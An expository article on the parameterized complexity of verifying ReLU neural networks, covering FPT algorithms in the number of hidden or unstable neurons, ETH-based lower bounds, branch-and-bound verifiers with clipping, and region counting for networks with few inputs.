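# Parameterized complexity and tractable cases of neural network verification

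## What is neural network verification, and when does a parameter make it tractable?

Neural network verification is the task of deciding whether a network's outputs stay within given limits for every input in a given set. For example, a car maker may want to know that no slight change to the pixels in a photo of a stop sign makes an image classifier label it a speed limit sign. Testing can find such a change, but a network that has passed a million tests may still fail on an input nobody tried. Verification uses a mathematical argument to cover every input in the set.

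Verifying ReLU networks, a very common kind, is coNP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on all instances. This result describes the worst instances but doesn't explain why they are hard. Researchers in parameterized complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, look for the reason by measuring running time against both the length of the instance and a second quantity, such as the number of inputs or layers. They ask whether verification stays manageable as long as that second quantity is small.

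### ReLU networks and a small example

A feedforward network sends d input numbers through L hidden layers of neurons to an output. A hidden neuron forms a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from the layer before, adds a constant (the bias), and so obtains a number z, its pre-activation. It passes on max(0, z), which is z itself if z is positive and 0 if not. Engineers call this function the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The output neuron also forms a weighted sum plus a bias, but applies no activation. In symbols, with h₀ = x and the maximum taken in each component,

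hᵢ = max(0, Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, L, and f(x) = Wh + b,

where h is the output of the last hidden layer.

Besides d and the depth L, three numbers describe the size of an instance: the width n (the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer), the total number m of hidden neurons, and the number N of bits needed to write down the whole instance, including the weights. Many papers also count the output as a layer, so their "two-layer" network has L = 1.

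A network small enough to check by hand is

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2).

The network has one input and one hidden layer of three neurons. Its output is 0 for x ≤ 0, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1, falls linearly back to 0 at x = 2, and stays at 0 after that.

A neuron is active on an input if its pre-activation there is above 0, and the activation pattern of an input is the set of hidden neurons active on it. The tent's three hidden neurons produce only four of the 2^3 = 8 conceivable patterns. An x above 1 is also above 0, so the second neuron is never active without the first, and similarly the third is never active without the second.

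| Inputs | Active neurons | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | none | 0 |
| 0 < x ≤ 1 | first | x |
| 1 < x ≤ 2 | first and second | 2 − x |
| x > 2 | all three | 0 |

A linear region is a set of inputs that share an activation pattern. Within it, each neuron either always passes on its pre-activation or always returns 0, so a network of any depth computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant).

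### The verification question

The usual task is to decide whether a network f maps every input in a permitted set P to an output in an acceptable set Q, written f(P) ⊆ Q. Both sets are polyhedra, meaning that finitely many linear inequalities describe each one. For an image classifier, P might contain all images in which each pixel differs from a given photograph by at most ε, and Q all lists of scores in which the correct label has the highest score.

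If P is the whole real line, the tent satisfies "f ≤ 1" but not "f ≤ 0.9", since any x strictly between 0.9 and 1.1, such as x = 1, is a counterexample.

Polyhedra are convenient because the network is affine inside each linear region, so finding the worst input there means maximizing a linear function subject to linear inequalities. This is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The region's border can be included because f is continuous. On the tent's second region, the program is to maximize x subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the answer is 1. However, a network may have an enormous number of regions, and there is no obvious way to tell which one contains a violation.

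The simplest case of verification has one output, no restriction on the input, and the claim that the output is never above 0. In the notation above, P is all of d-dimensional space and Q is (−∞, 0]. Positivity is the opposite problem of deciding whether f(x) > 0 for some x, which would refute the claim. Any other threshold can be changed to 0 by subtracting it from the output bias. For example, to test whether the tent stays at or below 0.9, we subtract 0.9 from its output bias. The new network has the value 0.1 at x = 1, so it is positive there and the tent exceeds 0.9. Subtracting 1 instead gives a network that is positive nowhere, so the tent never exceeds 1.

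In practice people verify networks on small bounded sets of inputs. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that this restriction does not make positivity easier to decide for networks with one hidden layer. If such a network has no biases, multiplying the input by a positive factor λ multiplies the output by λ, since max(0, λz) = λ·max(0, z). A network that is positive somewhere is therefore positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Suitable biases then shift a neighbourhood of the origin into any set that has an interior, however small. Verifying networks with one hidden layer on even a tiny box is therefore at least as hard as deciding positivity over all inputs for those without biases.

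### What coNP-completeness leaves open

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if its yes answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if its no answers do. The complete problems of a class are its hardest, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem would give P = NP. Katz and colleagues, who built the verifier Reluplex, reported in 2017 that finding a violation is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in both halves of the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). Verification is the complement of finding a violation, so it is coNP-complete.

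One of those flaws concerns the short proof that a violation exists. Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself as the proof, but did not show that it can be written with polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern, which takes one bit per hidden neuron. Given a pattern, solving a linear program either finds a violating input with that pattern or shows that none exists. A bound on the number of digits then follows from standard facts about linear programs. For the tent and the claim "f ≤ 0.9", the three bits "active, inactive, inactive" suffice as the proof.

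We can't tell from completeness which feature of an instance makes verification hard, because the hardness proof translates logical formulas into networks whose inputs, outputs and neurons all increase in number as the formulas get longer. The difficulty might come from the inputs alone, in which case a network with five inputs would be easy to verify no matter how many neurons it has, or it might come from the neurons. To separate these possibilities, we need a theory in which one feature can stay small while the rest of the instance grows.

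### Two ways of being polynomial

Parameterized complexity assigns each instance a number k, called the parameter. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time g(k) times a polynomial in the input size N. The function g can be any computable function, however fast it grows, but the polynomial must not depend on k. Membership in XP is a weaker guarantee, requiring an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for each fixed k but allowing the exponent to grow with k, as in N^k.

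With k fixed at 10, both 2^k·N and N^k are polynomials in N, so an algorithm with either running time counts as polynomial-time in classical complexity theory. For N = 1,000, 2^k·N is 1,024,000 steps, which takes about a millisecond on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. N^k is 10^30 steps, which would take the same machine about 32 trillion years. Doubling N doubles 2^k·N and multiplies N^k by 1,024.

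The definition of FPT concerns how running time grows with N, so an FPT algorithm can still be slow on a particular input. For example, an FPT algorithm that takes 2^(2^k)·N steps needs about 1.8 · 10^22 steps at k = 6 and N = 1,000, while an N^k-step algorithm needs only 10^18.

The standard examples of both classes are graph problems. Vertex cover is the problem of deciding whether k nodes can together touch every edge. At least one end of any edge must belong to the cover, so an algorithm can pick an edge, try each end in turn, delete the edges that the chosen node touches, and repeat. It stops after k choices, so the search has at most 2^k branches however large the graph is, and vertex cover is therefore FPT. Clique is the problem of deciding whether a graph contains k nodes that are all joined to one another. Trying every set of k nodes in a graph with v nodes takes about v^k steps,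 which puts clique in XP, but no one has found an FPT algorithm for it despite decades of work.

Some problems are not in XP unless P = NP. Colouring is the problem of deciding whether the nodes of a graph can be coloured with k colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. It is already NP-hard for k = 3, and an XP algorithm with parameter k would solve that case in polynomial time, which would imply P = NP. A problem that is NP-hard at some constant value of its parameter is called para-NP-hard, and keeping that parameter small does not help.

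### Reductions that respect the parameter

We can show that a problem is probably not FPT by giving a parameterized reduction to it from another problem that is probably not FPT. The reduction turns an instance with parameter k into an instance with the same answer and a parameter k′ that is bounded by a function of k alone. Its running time must be at most g(k) times a polynomial in the size of the original instance, for some function g.

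The last condition matters because many classical reductions violate it. For example, a graph with v nodes has a vertex cover of size k exactly when it has an independent set, a set of nodes with no edges between them, of size v − k. This is a valid ordinary reduction between the two problems, but not a parameterized one, because v − k depends on the size of the graph. The fast algorithm for vertex cover therefore doesn't help find small independent sets. By contrast, swapping edges and non-edges turns a clique of size k into an independent set of size k. Since the parameter doesn't change, clique and independent set are equally hard as parameterized problems.

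The same condition makes hardness proofs about networks harder to construct. Suppose we want to reduce clique to positivity, with the number of inputs as the parameter. An ordinary NP-hardness proof can give the network one input for every node of the graph, but a parameterized reduction must encode the search for a clique of k nodes in a network whose number of inputs depends only on k, however large the graph is. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) name this as the key difficulty of their construction in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*.

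### The W-hierarchy

The W-hierarchy ranks problems that are probably not FPT by difficulty. It does so by comparing them with weighted circuit satisfiability, a problem about Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through NOT, AND and OR gates into one output. The problem is to decide whether the output can be made true by setting exactly k inputs to true and all others to false. The parameter is k.

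A gate is large if it has three or more incoming wires. A problem is in W[t] if a parameterized reduction translates it into circuits of bounded depth in which every path from an input to the output passes through at most t large gates.

- Clique needs one input per node. For every pair of nodes u and w without an edge, a small OR gate checks "not u or not w", and one large AND gate collects all these checks. Every path meets one large gate, so clique is in W[1].
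- Dominating set asks for k nodes such that every node of the graph is either one of them or a neighbour of one. Each node now needs its own OR gate over itself and all its neighbours, which may be many, and a large AND gate collects the results. Paths meet two large gates, which places the problem in W[2].

Each of the two is also complete for its level. An FPT algorithm for clique would give one for every problem in W[1].

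At the top stands W[P], which limits neither the depth nor the number of large gates. It has a second description that is often easier to use. A problem is in W[P] if its yes answers have proofs of at most g(k)·log N bits that an FPT algorithm can check. That many bits suffice to name g(k) items on a list of length N. Trying all such proofs takes about N^g(k) rounds, which is why W[P] lies within XP. The classes line up as

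FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ W[P] ⊆ XP.

FPT and XP provably differ, so at least one of these inclusions is strict, and most researchers believe that all of them are. A W[1]-hardness proof is therefore strong evidence against a fast algorithm, but it depends on an unproven conjecture, as an NP-hardness proof does in classical complexity theory.

### Why the hardness proofs concern violations

Like NP, W[1] and its relatives consist of questions about existence, such as whether some choice of k true inputs works. Positivity is also such a question, namely whether some input gives an output above 0. Verification has the opposite form because the property must hold for all inputs. Papers therefore prove that finding a violation is hard and then transfer the result to verification.

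Any algorithm that decides whether a violation exists also decides whether the claim holds, in the same running time, if we swap its yes and no answers. An FPT algorithm for one question is therefore an FPT algorithm for the other. The prefix "co" marks this swap, as in the definitions in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025). For example, if positivity is W[1]-hard for some parameter, the claim "the output is never above 0" is coW[1]-hard for the same parameter. That claim is a special case of f(P) ⊆ Q, so general verification is at least as hard. An algorithm for general verification also solves the special case, but the converse need not hold.

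Proving a bound can take a longer argument than refuting one. For the tent function, a single input refutes "f ≤ 0.9", but proving "f ≤ 1" by the same elementary means requires checking all four regions.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis, and its probable fall

W[1]-hardness does not rule out an algorithm that finds cliques in time v^√k, which for k = 100 would be v^10 instead of v^100. To rule out such improvements, researchers have relied on a stronger conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to v variables satisfies a list of conditions (clauses), each of which is an OR of at most three variables or negated variables. Trying all assignments takes about 2^v steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^o(v) steps, where o(v) stands for anything that grows more slowly than v, such as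 v/log v.

Under the ETH, no algorithm finds a clique of size k in a graph with v nodes in time g(k)·v^o(k), for any function g. The exponent must grow at least linearly in k, written v^Ω(k). A parameterized reduction carries this bound over to the target problem, but the bound weakens if the new parameter k′ grows faster than linearly in k. For example, if k′ = 3k, the target problem has no g(k′)·N^o(k′) algorithm for inputs of size N, but if k′ = k^2, the reduction only rules out exponents that grow more slowly than √k′.

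In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released a paper in which an AI system presents an algorithm for 3-SAT that runs in time 2^o(v). If either is correct, the ETH is false. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI had checked its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the ETH, agreed to lead an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. They added that their involvement did not amount to certification. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but one that still refutes the ETH. A machine-checked proof leaves little room for an error in the argument, and some specialists already describe the ETH as refuted. Eurasia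 Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, from December 2026, still treats both results as claims.

Neither algorithm is practical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) cites a remark from one of the two papers that its bound beats trying all assignments only when the logarithm of the number of clauses exceeds 8,000, and no computer will ever store a formula that large.

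The ETH implies the bound for clique, but the bound could hold even if the ETH is false. Ye (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, therefore assumes the clique bound directly and notes that the new 3-SAT algorithm does not yield a g(k)·v^o(k) algorithm for clique. Ye also considers a faster clique algorithm, published by Vassilevska Williams and Zamir in 2026, which lowers the exponent by a constant factor but leaves it linear in k.

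A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not speed up clique, even though any clique instance can be written as a formula, because of the formula's size. In a clique problem with k rows of k nodes each, where the clique must contain one node from every row, about k·log k bits specify the choice. But a condition that forbids two unconnected nodes has to mention all the bits of both, so its length grows with k, and splitting it into pieces of three introduces new variables. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026) finds that the direct encodings all have either long conditions or extra variables, and that the new algorithms are not known to beat the obvious running time of 2^O(k log k) by more than a constant factor in the exponent.

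Papers on network verification from before October 2026 state their lower bounds under the ETH, and readers now have to check which problem each proof reduces from. If it is clique, the clique hypothesis can replace the ETH and the bound is unchanged. W[1]-hardness never depended on the ETH; it rests on the conjecture that FPT and W[1] differ. A bound such as "no algorithm runs in time 2^o(k)" usually comes from a reduction from 3-SAT, so if the new proofs against the ETH are right, it has lost its support, though it may still be true. As *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains, the speed-up extends to problems that can be translated back into 3-SAT without inflating the number of variables, and nobody seems to have such a translation for several graph problems whose solutions must be connected.

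## How does the running time depend on the number of hidden neurons?

The hidden neurons are the only part of a ReLU network that isn't linear. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that if every neuron passed on its weighted sum unchanged, finding a violation would take only a single linear program. Each hidden neuron is either active or inactive, so m neurons allow at most 2^m combinations, and an algorithm can try them all.

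### One linear program per activation pattern

Suppose we want to know whether f(x) > 0 for some x in a polyhedron P. For each of the 2^m activation patterns, the algorithm sets up a linear program with a variable for every input and every hidden neuron. If a neuron is active in the pattern, its pre-activation z must be at least 0 and its output must equal z. If it is inactive, z must be at most 0 and its output must be 0. The program maximizes f(x) over all x in P that meet these conditions. The network is positive somewhere in P exactly when at least one program reaches a value above 0. For a general output set Q, the algorithm solves one program for each pattern and each inequality of Q, and maximizes the amount by which the output violates that inequality.

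Each linear program is about as large as the network itself, so the total time is 2^m·poly(N), where poly(N) is a polynomial in N. Verification is therefore FPT in m. The number of inputs and the size of the weights affect only the polynomial factor. A network with 20 hidden neurons needs about a million linear programs per inequality, even if its input is a photograph with a million pixels. A network with 100 hidden neurons needs about 10^30 linear programs per inequality.

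Sälzer and Lange used this argument to place the problem in NP. They concluded that verification takes polynomial time if the number of nonlinear neurons is bounded. Their earlier conference paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), identified the number of ReLU neurons as the parameter behind the hardness. The same method works for any activation function made of K linear pieces, with K^m in place of 2^m.

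### A lower bound from 3-SAT

Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), no algorithm can reduce the 2^m factor in the running time to 2^o(m), even for networks with one hidden layer and inputs between 0 and 1. The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with v variables and c clauses into a network with about v + c neurons.

The network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A literal is a variable or its negation, and we give it the value xᵢ or 1 − xᵢ accordingly. For a clause C, let s_C(x) be the sum of the values of its literals. For example, "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" has s_C(x) = x₁ + x₂ + 1 − x₃. The network computes

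f(x) = −Σ_C max(0, 1 − s_C(x)) − Σᵢ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ).

The first sum penalizes clauses that are not true, and the second penalizes inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. We can assume that no variable occurs twice in a clause, since a repeated literal is redundant and a clause with both a variable and its negation is always true. Then the maximum of f is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at most −1 if it isn't.

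Suppose first that some assignment satisfies the formula. At the corresponding point, every clause contains a literal of value 1, so both sums are 0 and f(x) = 0. Since f is never positive, this is the maximum.

Now suppose that no assignment satisfies the formula, and take any x in the box. Round each xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1, and let δᵢ = min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) be the distance it moves. The rounded point is an assignment, so it makes some clause C false, and every literal of C equals 0 there. At x, each of these literals equals the δᵢ of its variable. Let D be the sum of these δᵢ. The clause C lowers f(x) by at least 1 − D, and the second sum lowers it by at least D. Hence f(x) ≤ −1.

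The smallest unsatisfiable formula, "x and not x", illustrates both penalties. At x = 0 or x = 1, one of the clauses subtracts 1 from f. At x = ½, each clause subtracts ½ and the second sum subtracts another ½, so f(½) = −1.5.

If we add ½ to the output bias, the network is positive somewhere in the box exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network uses one hidden neuron per clause. Since min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) = xᵢ − max(0, 2xᵢ − 1), it also uses one per variable, plus a single neuron that outputs the sum of all xᵢ unchanged, which works because the sum is never negative. A formula with v variables and c clauses therefore gives m = v + c + 1 hidden neurons.

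The ETH bounds running time in terms of v, but a formula can have on the order of v^3 clauses, and a 2^o(m) algorithm might then be slower than trying all assignments. For any ε > 0, the sparsification lemma of Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane replaces a 3-SAT formula by at most 2^(εv) formulas with at most K·v clauses each, where K depends only on ε. The original is satisfiable exactly when at least one of them is. The networks built from these formulas have at most (K + 1)v + 1 neurons each, so a 2^o(m) algorithm would decide each formula in 2^o(v) steps and all of them in 2^(εv + o(v)) steps. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, this would contradict the ETH.

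### How far the lower bound holds

Sälzer and Lange's published reduction produces the same function plus the constant v/2, using 2v + c neurons. They needed only NP-hardness, so it was enough that the output reaches exactly v/2 when the formula is satisfiable. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives another linear-size reduction, with four neurons per clause. The network's maximum over the box is exactly (c − w)/3, where w is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. Together with the sparsification lemma, this reduction gives the same lower bound.

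Soltanalian tests whether the hardness depends on finely tuned weights. He adds independent random noise with standard deviation 2^−11 to every weight and bias, and shows that no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every network perturbed this way, unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. The gap of 1 in the function f is too small for this proof, since the noise in thousands of weights could add up to more than 1. Soltanalian therefore starts from formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. The gap is then c/30, which grows as fast as the total effect of the noise.

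*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, under the ETH, no algorithm can estimate a network's robustness to within a factor of about ln m in time 2^o(m^a), where a is some positive constant. If a is less than 1, this result leaves open the possibility of algorithms faster than 2^m, which the derivation above rules out for exact verification.

If the 3-SAT algorithms announced in October 2026 are correct, they solve verification in time 2^o(m) for the networks that we built from formulas. They would not obviously help with other networks, because translating a network directly into a formula means encoding a linear program's arithmetic bit by bit, which takes far more than m variables.

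### Counting only the unstable neurons

On a small set of inputs P, many neurons never switch between active and inactive. A neuron is unstable on P if its pre-activation is positive for some inputs in P and negative for others, and stable otherwise. For example, the three neurons of the tent function from the previous section have pre-activations x, x − 1 and x − 2. For inputs between 0.5 and 1.5, the first is always positive and the third always negative, so only the second neuron is unstable. Two linear programs are then enough to answer any question about the output, instead of the eight needed to check all conceivable activation patterns.

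If we know which u neurons are unstable, we only have to try both phases for those, and the time falls from 2^m·poly(N) to 2^u·poly(N). The lower bound also holds for u. Since u is never larger than m, an algorithm running in time 2^o(u)·poly(N) would also run in time 2^o(m)·poly(N).

Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, remove stable neurons before the search begins. They delete neurons that are always inactive, because these contribute 0. They also merge all the always-active neurons in a layer into as many neurons as the next layer has, which is possible because always-active neurons act linearly. They work backwards from the last hidden layer, because the output layer is usually small. The reduced network computes exactly the same outputs on P. In their experiments, it had 10.6 times fewer ReLU neurons on average and 95 times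 fewer in the best case.

The speed-up was much smaller. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, ran 1.5 times faster on average on the reduced networks. Deleting stable neurons reduces the time needed for each linear program or bound, but it leaves u unchanged, and u determines how many cases the search may have to examine.

### Deciding which neurons are unstable

Stability is easy to decide for a neuron in the first hidden layer. Its pre-activation is a linear function of the inputs plus a constant, so two linear programs find its minimum and maximum on P. From the second layer on, deciding stability is NP-hard. The reduction adds a second hidden layer to the network f from the lower bound, with a single neuron whose pre-activation is f(x) + ½. At the centre of the box, where every xᵢ is ½, this pre-activation is at most ½ − v/2, which is negative for v ≥ 2. The neuron is therefore unstable exactly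 when its pre-activation is positive somewhere, which happens exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Zhong and colleagues prove hardness in the same way, by applying a ReLU to the output of a network. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that positivity is NP-hard for one hidden layer. The problem gets no easier on a small input set, so it is also NP-hard to decide whether a neuron in the second layer can ever become active on a tiny box.

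Verifiers therefore use bounds that are quick to compute but may be too wide. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes the smallest and largest possible weighted sum from the range of each incoming value. It ignores how neurons' outputs depend on each other. If two neurons both output the same x between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic only places it between −1 and 1.

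Linear bound propagation keeps more information by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the inputs. If the current bounds place z between l and r, with l < 0 < r, the method bounds max(0, z) above by the line r(z − l)/(r − l) and below by the line αz, where α can be any number between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines back through the layers gives linear bounds in terms of x, whose minimum and maximum over a box are easy to compute.

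Both methods find some stable neurons and leave all the others undecided, including some that are also stable. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with two inputs and four hidden neurons. Quick bounds leave all four undecided and put the pre-activation of one second-layer neuron between −0.16 and 0.9. A linear program narrows this range to between 0 and 0.9, which shows that the neuron is stable and leaves three undecided. A verifier that uses only quick bounds has a worst case of 2^û, where û is the number of undecided neurons and may be well above u.

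### Reaching 2^u without knowing the unstable neurons

Although deciding stability is hard, we can still reach a running time of 2^u·poly(N) by building up the linear regions one neuron at a time, in the order of the layers.

The algorithm starts with the whole set P. At each step it has a polyhedron R of inputs on which every earlier neuron has a fixed phase, active or inactive. The pre-activation z of the next neuron is then affine on R, so two linear programs find its minimum and maximum there.

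- If the maximum is at most 0, the neuron is inactive on all of R, and the algorithm moves on to the next neuron.
- If the minimum is at least 0, the neuron is active on all of R, and the algorithm also moves on.
- Otherwise, the algorithm splits R into the part with z ≥ 0 and the part with z ≤ 0, and continues with each part separately.

Once all m neurons have been assigned a phase, the network is affine on the remaining polyhedron, and solving one more linear program gives its largest output there.

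The steps form a tree. A split occurs only if z takes both signs on R, and therefore on P, which contains R, so the neuron is unstable. Each path from the root thus contains at most u splits, and the tree has at most 2^u leaves. Each path has m steps, so the algorithm solves at most 2m·2^u linear programs to build the tree and 2^u more at the leaves. It does not need to determine which neurons are unstable on P as a whole, which was the NP-hard question.

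For the tent on the whole real line, all three neurons are unstable. The first split separates x ≤ 0 from x ≥ 0. On the left part, the other two neurons are inactive, so no further split is needed. The right part splits at 1, and the part beyond 1 splits again at 2. The tree therefore has four leaves, fewer than 2^u = 8.

The running time is proportional to the number of regions, which is at most 2^u. A network with few inputs has far fewer regions than that, and Froese and colleagues use this to get an algorithm that runs in time N^(dL + O(1)).

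### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers use branch and bound, which also splits the problem into cases but tries to avoid splitting every case fully. To prove that f(x) ≥ 0 on P, the verifier first computes a lower bound on f, usually by linear bound propagation. If the bound is at least 0, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier picks an undecided neuron from any layer, creates one subproblem in which it is active and one in which it is inactive, and bounds f again in each. It discards a subproblem as soon as the bound proves the claim there. If a subproblem has no undecided neurons left, a linear program settles it exactly.

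In the worst case no bound is good enough until every neuron has a phase, and the verifier examines 2^û subproblems. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, point out that every neuron that becomes stable halves this number. They work through a network with two hidden neurons,

f(x) = max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂), with z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7,

where x₁ lies between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1. The range of z₁ is −2 to 22 and that of z₂ is −13 to 5, so both neurons are unstable. Linear bound propagation with α = 1 gives f(x) ≥ −19/6, which doesn't settle whether f can be negative.

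Suppose the verifier splits on the first neuron and looks at the case z₁ ≤ 0. This means x₁ ≤ 7x₂ − 6, and since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ is also at most 1. The largest possible value of z₂ falls from 5 to −3. The second neuron is therefore also inactive, so f is 0 throughout this case and the verifier doesn't need a second split.

The case z₁ ≥ 0 contains a violation. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the pre-activations are z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 2, so f = −1.

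### Making neurons stable during the search

The first case of this example was short because the split on one neuron also settled the other. Many verifiers miss such effects because they compute the ranges of the hidden neurons only once, at the start. Recomputing them for every subproblem takes too long. In the example, such a verifier would still record a range of −13 to 5 for z₂ after the split.

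In 2024, Duong and colleagues presented VeriStable, a verifier that, after each split, tightens the ranges of the remaining neurons and checks which have become stable under the choices made so far. It solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, the verifier it extends, but it also added parallel search and restarts, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the stability checks alone.

Zhou and colleagues use a method they call clipping, which takes less computation. Every split gives a linear inequality that the inputs must satisfy, and clipping uses this inequality in one of two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains all the inputs still allowed, then updates every neuron's range on the smaller box. In the example, x₁ now lies between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 5/7 and 1, which lowers the maximum of z₂ to −19/7. Complete clipping optimizes the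 range of one neuron directly and finds the exact maximum of −3.

With a single inequality, complete clipping reduces to a problem in one variable, which sorting solves exactly. With several inequalities, it handles them one at a time and gives a valid but not always optimal bound. In a test on one aircraft collision-avoidance problem, a round of clipping took 0.0028 seconds, while a commercial linear programming solver stopped after ten iterations took 2.47 seconds. The two had about the same average error.

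Zhou and colleagues measured how complete clipping affects the search by adding it to β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that splits on neurons. They ran both versions on the same hardware, using image classifiers from earlier studies and from the annual verification competition. The table gives the share of properties each version proved, and the average number of subproblems and seconds per proved property.

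| Benchmark | Proved, without → with clipping | Subproblems | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv (CIFAR) | 45.5% → 45.5% | 12,621 → 1,037 | 5.26 → 1.35 |
| cifar10-resnet | 83.3% → 86.1% | 2,106 → 478 | 9.17 → 6.06 |
| oval22 | 66.7% → 73.3% | 30,950 → 20,191 | 29.39 → 28.15 |
| cifar100-2024 | 59.5% → 63.0% | 1,536 → 153 | 8.15 → 6.59 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 67.5% → 70.0% | 831 → 188 | 8.65 → 9.48 |

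The first row is the cleanest comparison, because both versions proved the same share of properties. In the other rows, the averages with clipping include extra properties, which are probably harder. On CNN-A-Adv, the number of subproblems fell by a factor of 12, or about 2^3.6. Making three or four more neurons stable would have the same effect in the worst-case formula. The time fell by a factor of only 4, because clipping itself takes time.

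The time spent on clipping limits how many neurons are worth clipping. On another CIFAR network, clipping the 20 most promising neurons in each layer reduced the average number of subproblems from 6,109 to 4,462 and left the average time at 4.2 seconds. Clipping all neurons reduced the subproblems to 1,882 but raised the time to 8.2 seconds, and the verifier proved 85 properties instead of 86 because one timed out.

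Clipping also helps verifiers that split the input box instead of the neurons, which is common when a network has few inputs. On the collision-avoidance networks, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems from 7.2 million to 1.5 million and the total time from 281 to 169 seconds. On the nn4sys benchmark, it halved the number of subproblems, but the time rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. The largest gain came on controllers for a simulated quadrotor, where the verifier has to cover a large region of possible states. It finished in about 22 hours with complete clipping, but did not finish within three days without clipping.

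## Is verification polynomial when the number of inputs is fixed?

Verification takes polynomial time if the number of inputs d and the number of hidden layers L are both fixed. A network with few inputs has a limited number of linear regions, so an algorithm can visit all of them in time n^(Ld)·poly(N), where n is the network's width. Fixing d alone does not make this algorithm polynomial, because L is also in the exponent.

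### Counting the regions of one hidden layer

The pre-activation of a neuron in the first hidden layer is an affine function of the input. It is zero on a hyperplane, which is a point if d = 1, a line if d = 2 and a plane if d = 3. The neuron is active on one side of the hyperplane and inactive on the other. A layer of n neurons therefore gives n hyperplanes, called a hyperplane arrangement, which cut the input space into cells. In a network with one hidden layer, the cells are the linear regions.

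The number of cells is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. For d = 2, we can check this by drawing the lines one at a time. The k-th line crosses the earlier lines in at most k − 1 points, which divide it into at most k pieces. Each piece splits one existing cell in two, so the line adds at most k cells. The empty plane is a single cell, so 20 lines produce at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 cells. Twenty neurons have 2^20 = 1,048,576 conceivable activation patterns, and with two inputs at least 99.98% of them never occur. The same argument works in higher dimensions, where the older hyperplanes divide each new one into cells of one dimension less.

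*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) credits this formula to Thomas Zaslavsky, who published it in 1975. It adds that hyperplanes reach the bound when they are in general position, meaning that a small shift doesn't change the number of cells.

| Inputs d | Cells, 20 neurons | Cells, 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 101 |
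| 2 | 211 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 1,351 | 166,751 |
| 5 | 21,700 | 79,375,496 |
| 10 | 616,666 | about 1.9 · 10^13 |
| n or more | 1,048,576 | about 1.3 · 10^30 |

For a fixed number of inputs d, the number of activation patterns that can occur in a first layer of n neurons grows like n^d, but the saving over trying all 2^n patterns disappears as d approaches n. With 20 neurons and ten inputs, more than half of all patterns can occur. A photograph usually has more pixels than the first layer has neurons, in which case the formula gives 2^n.

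### Finding the cells

A small number of cells is not enough for a fast algorithm, because the algorithm must still find which 211 of about a million possible patterns occur. The 2^u algorithm from the previous section can find them by adding the neurons one at a time. For 20 neurons and two inputs, it solves at most 2,700 linear programs. In 1986, Edelsbrunner, O'Rourke and Seidel published a faster method that lists all cells in O(n^d) time for fixed d.

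*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) uses such a method to prove that verifying a network with one hidden layer takes polynomial time in the number of neurons if everything else is fixed. This does not conflict with NP-hardness, because the networks used to prove hardness need one input for every variable of the formula.

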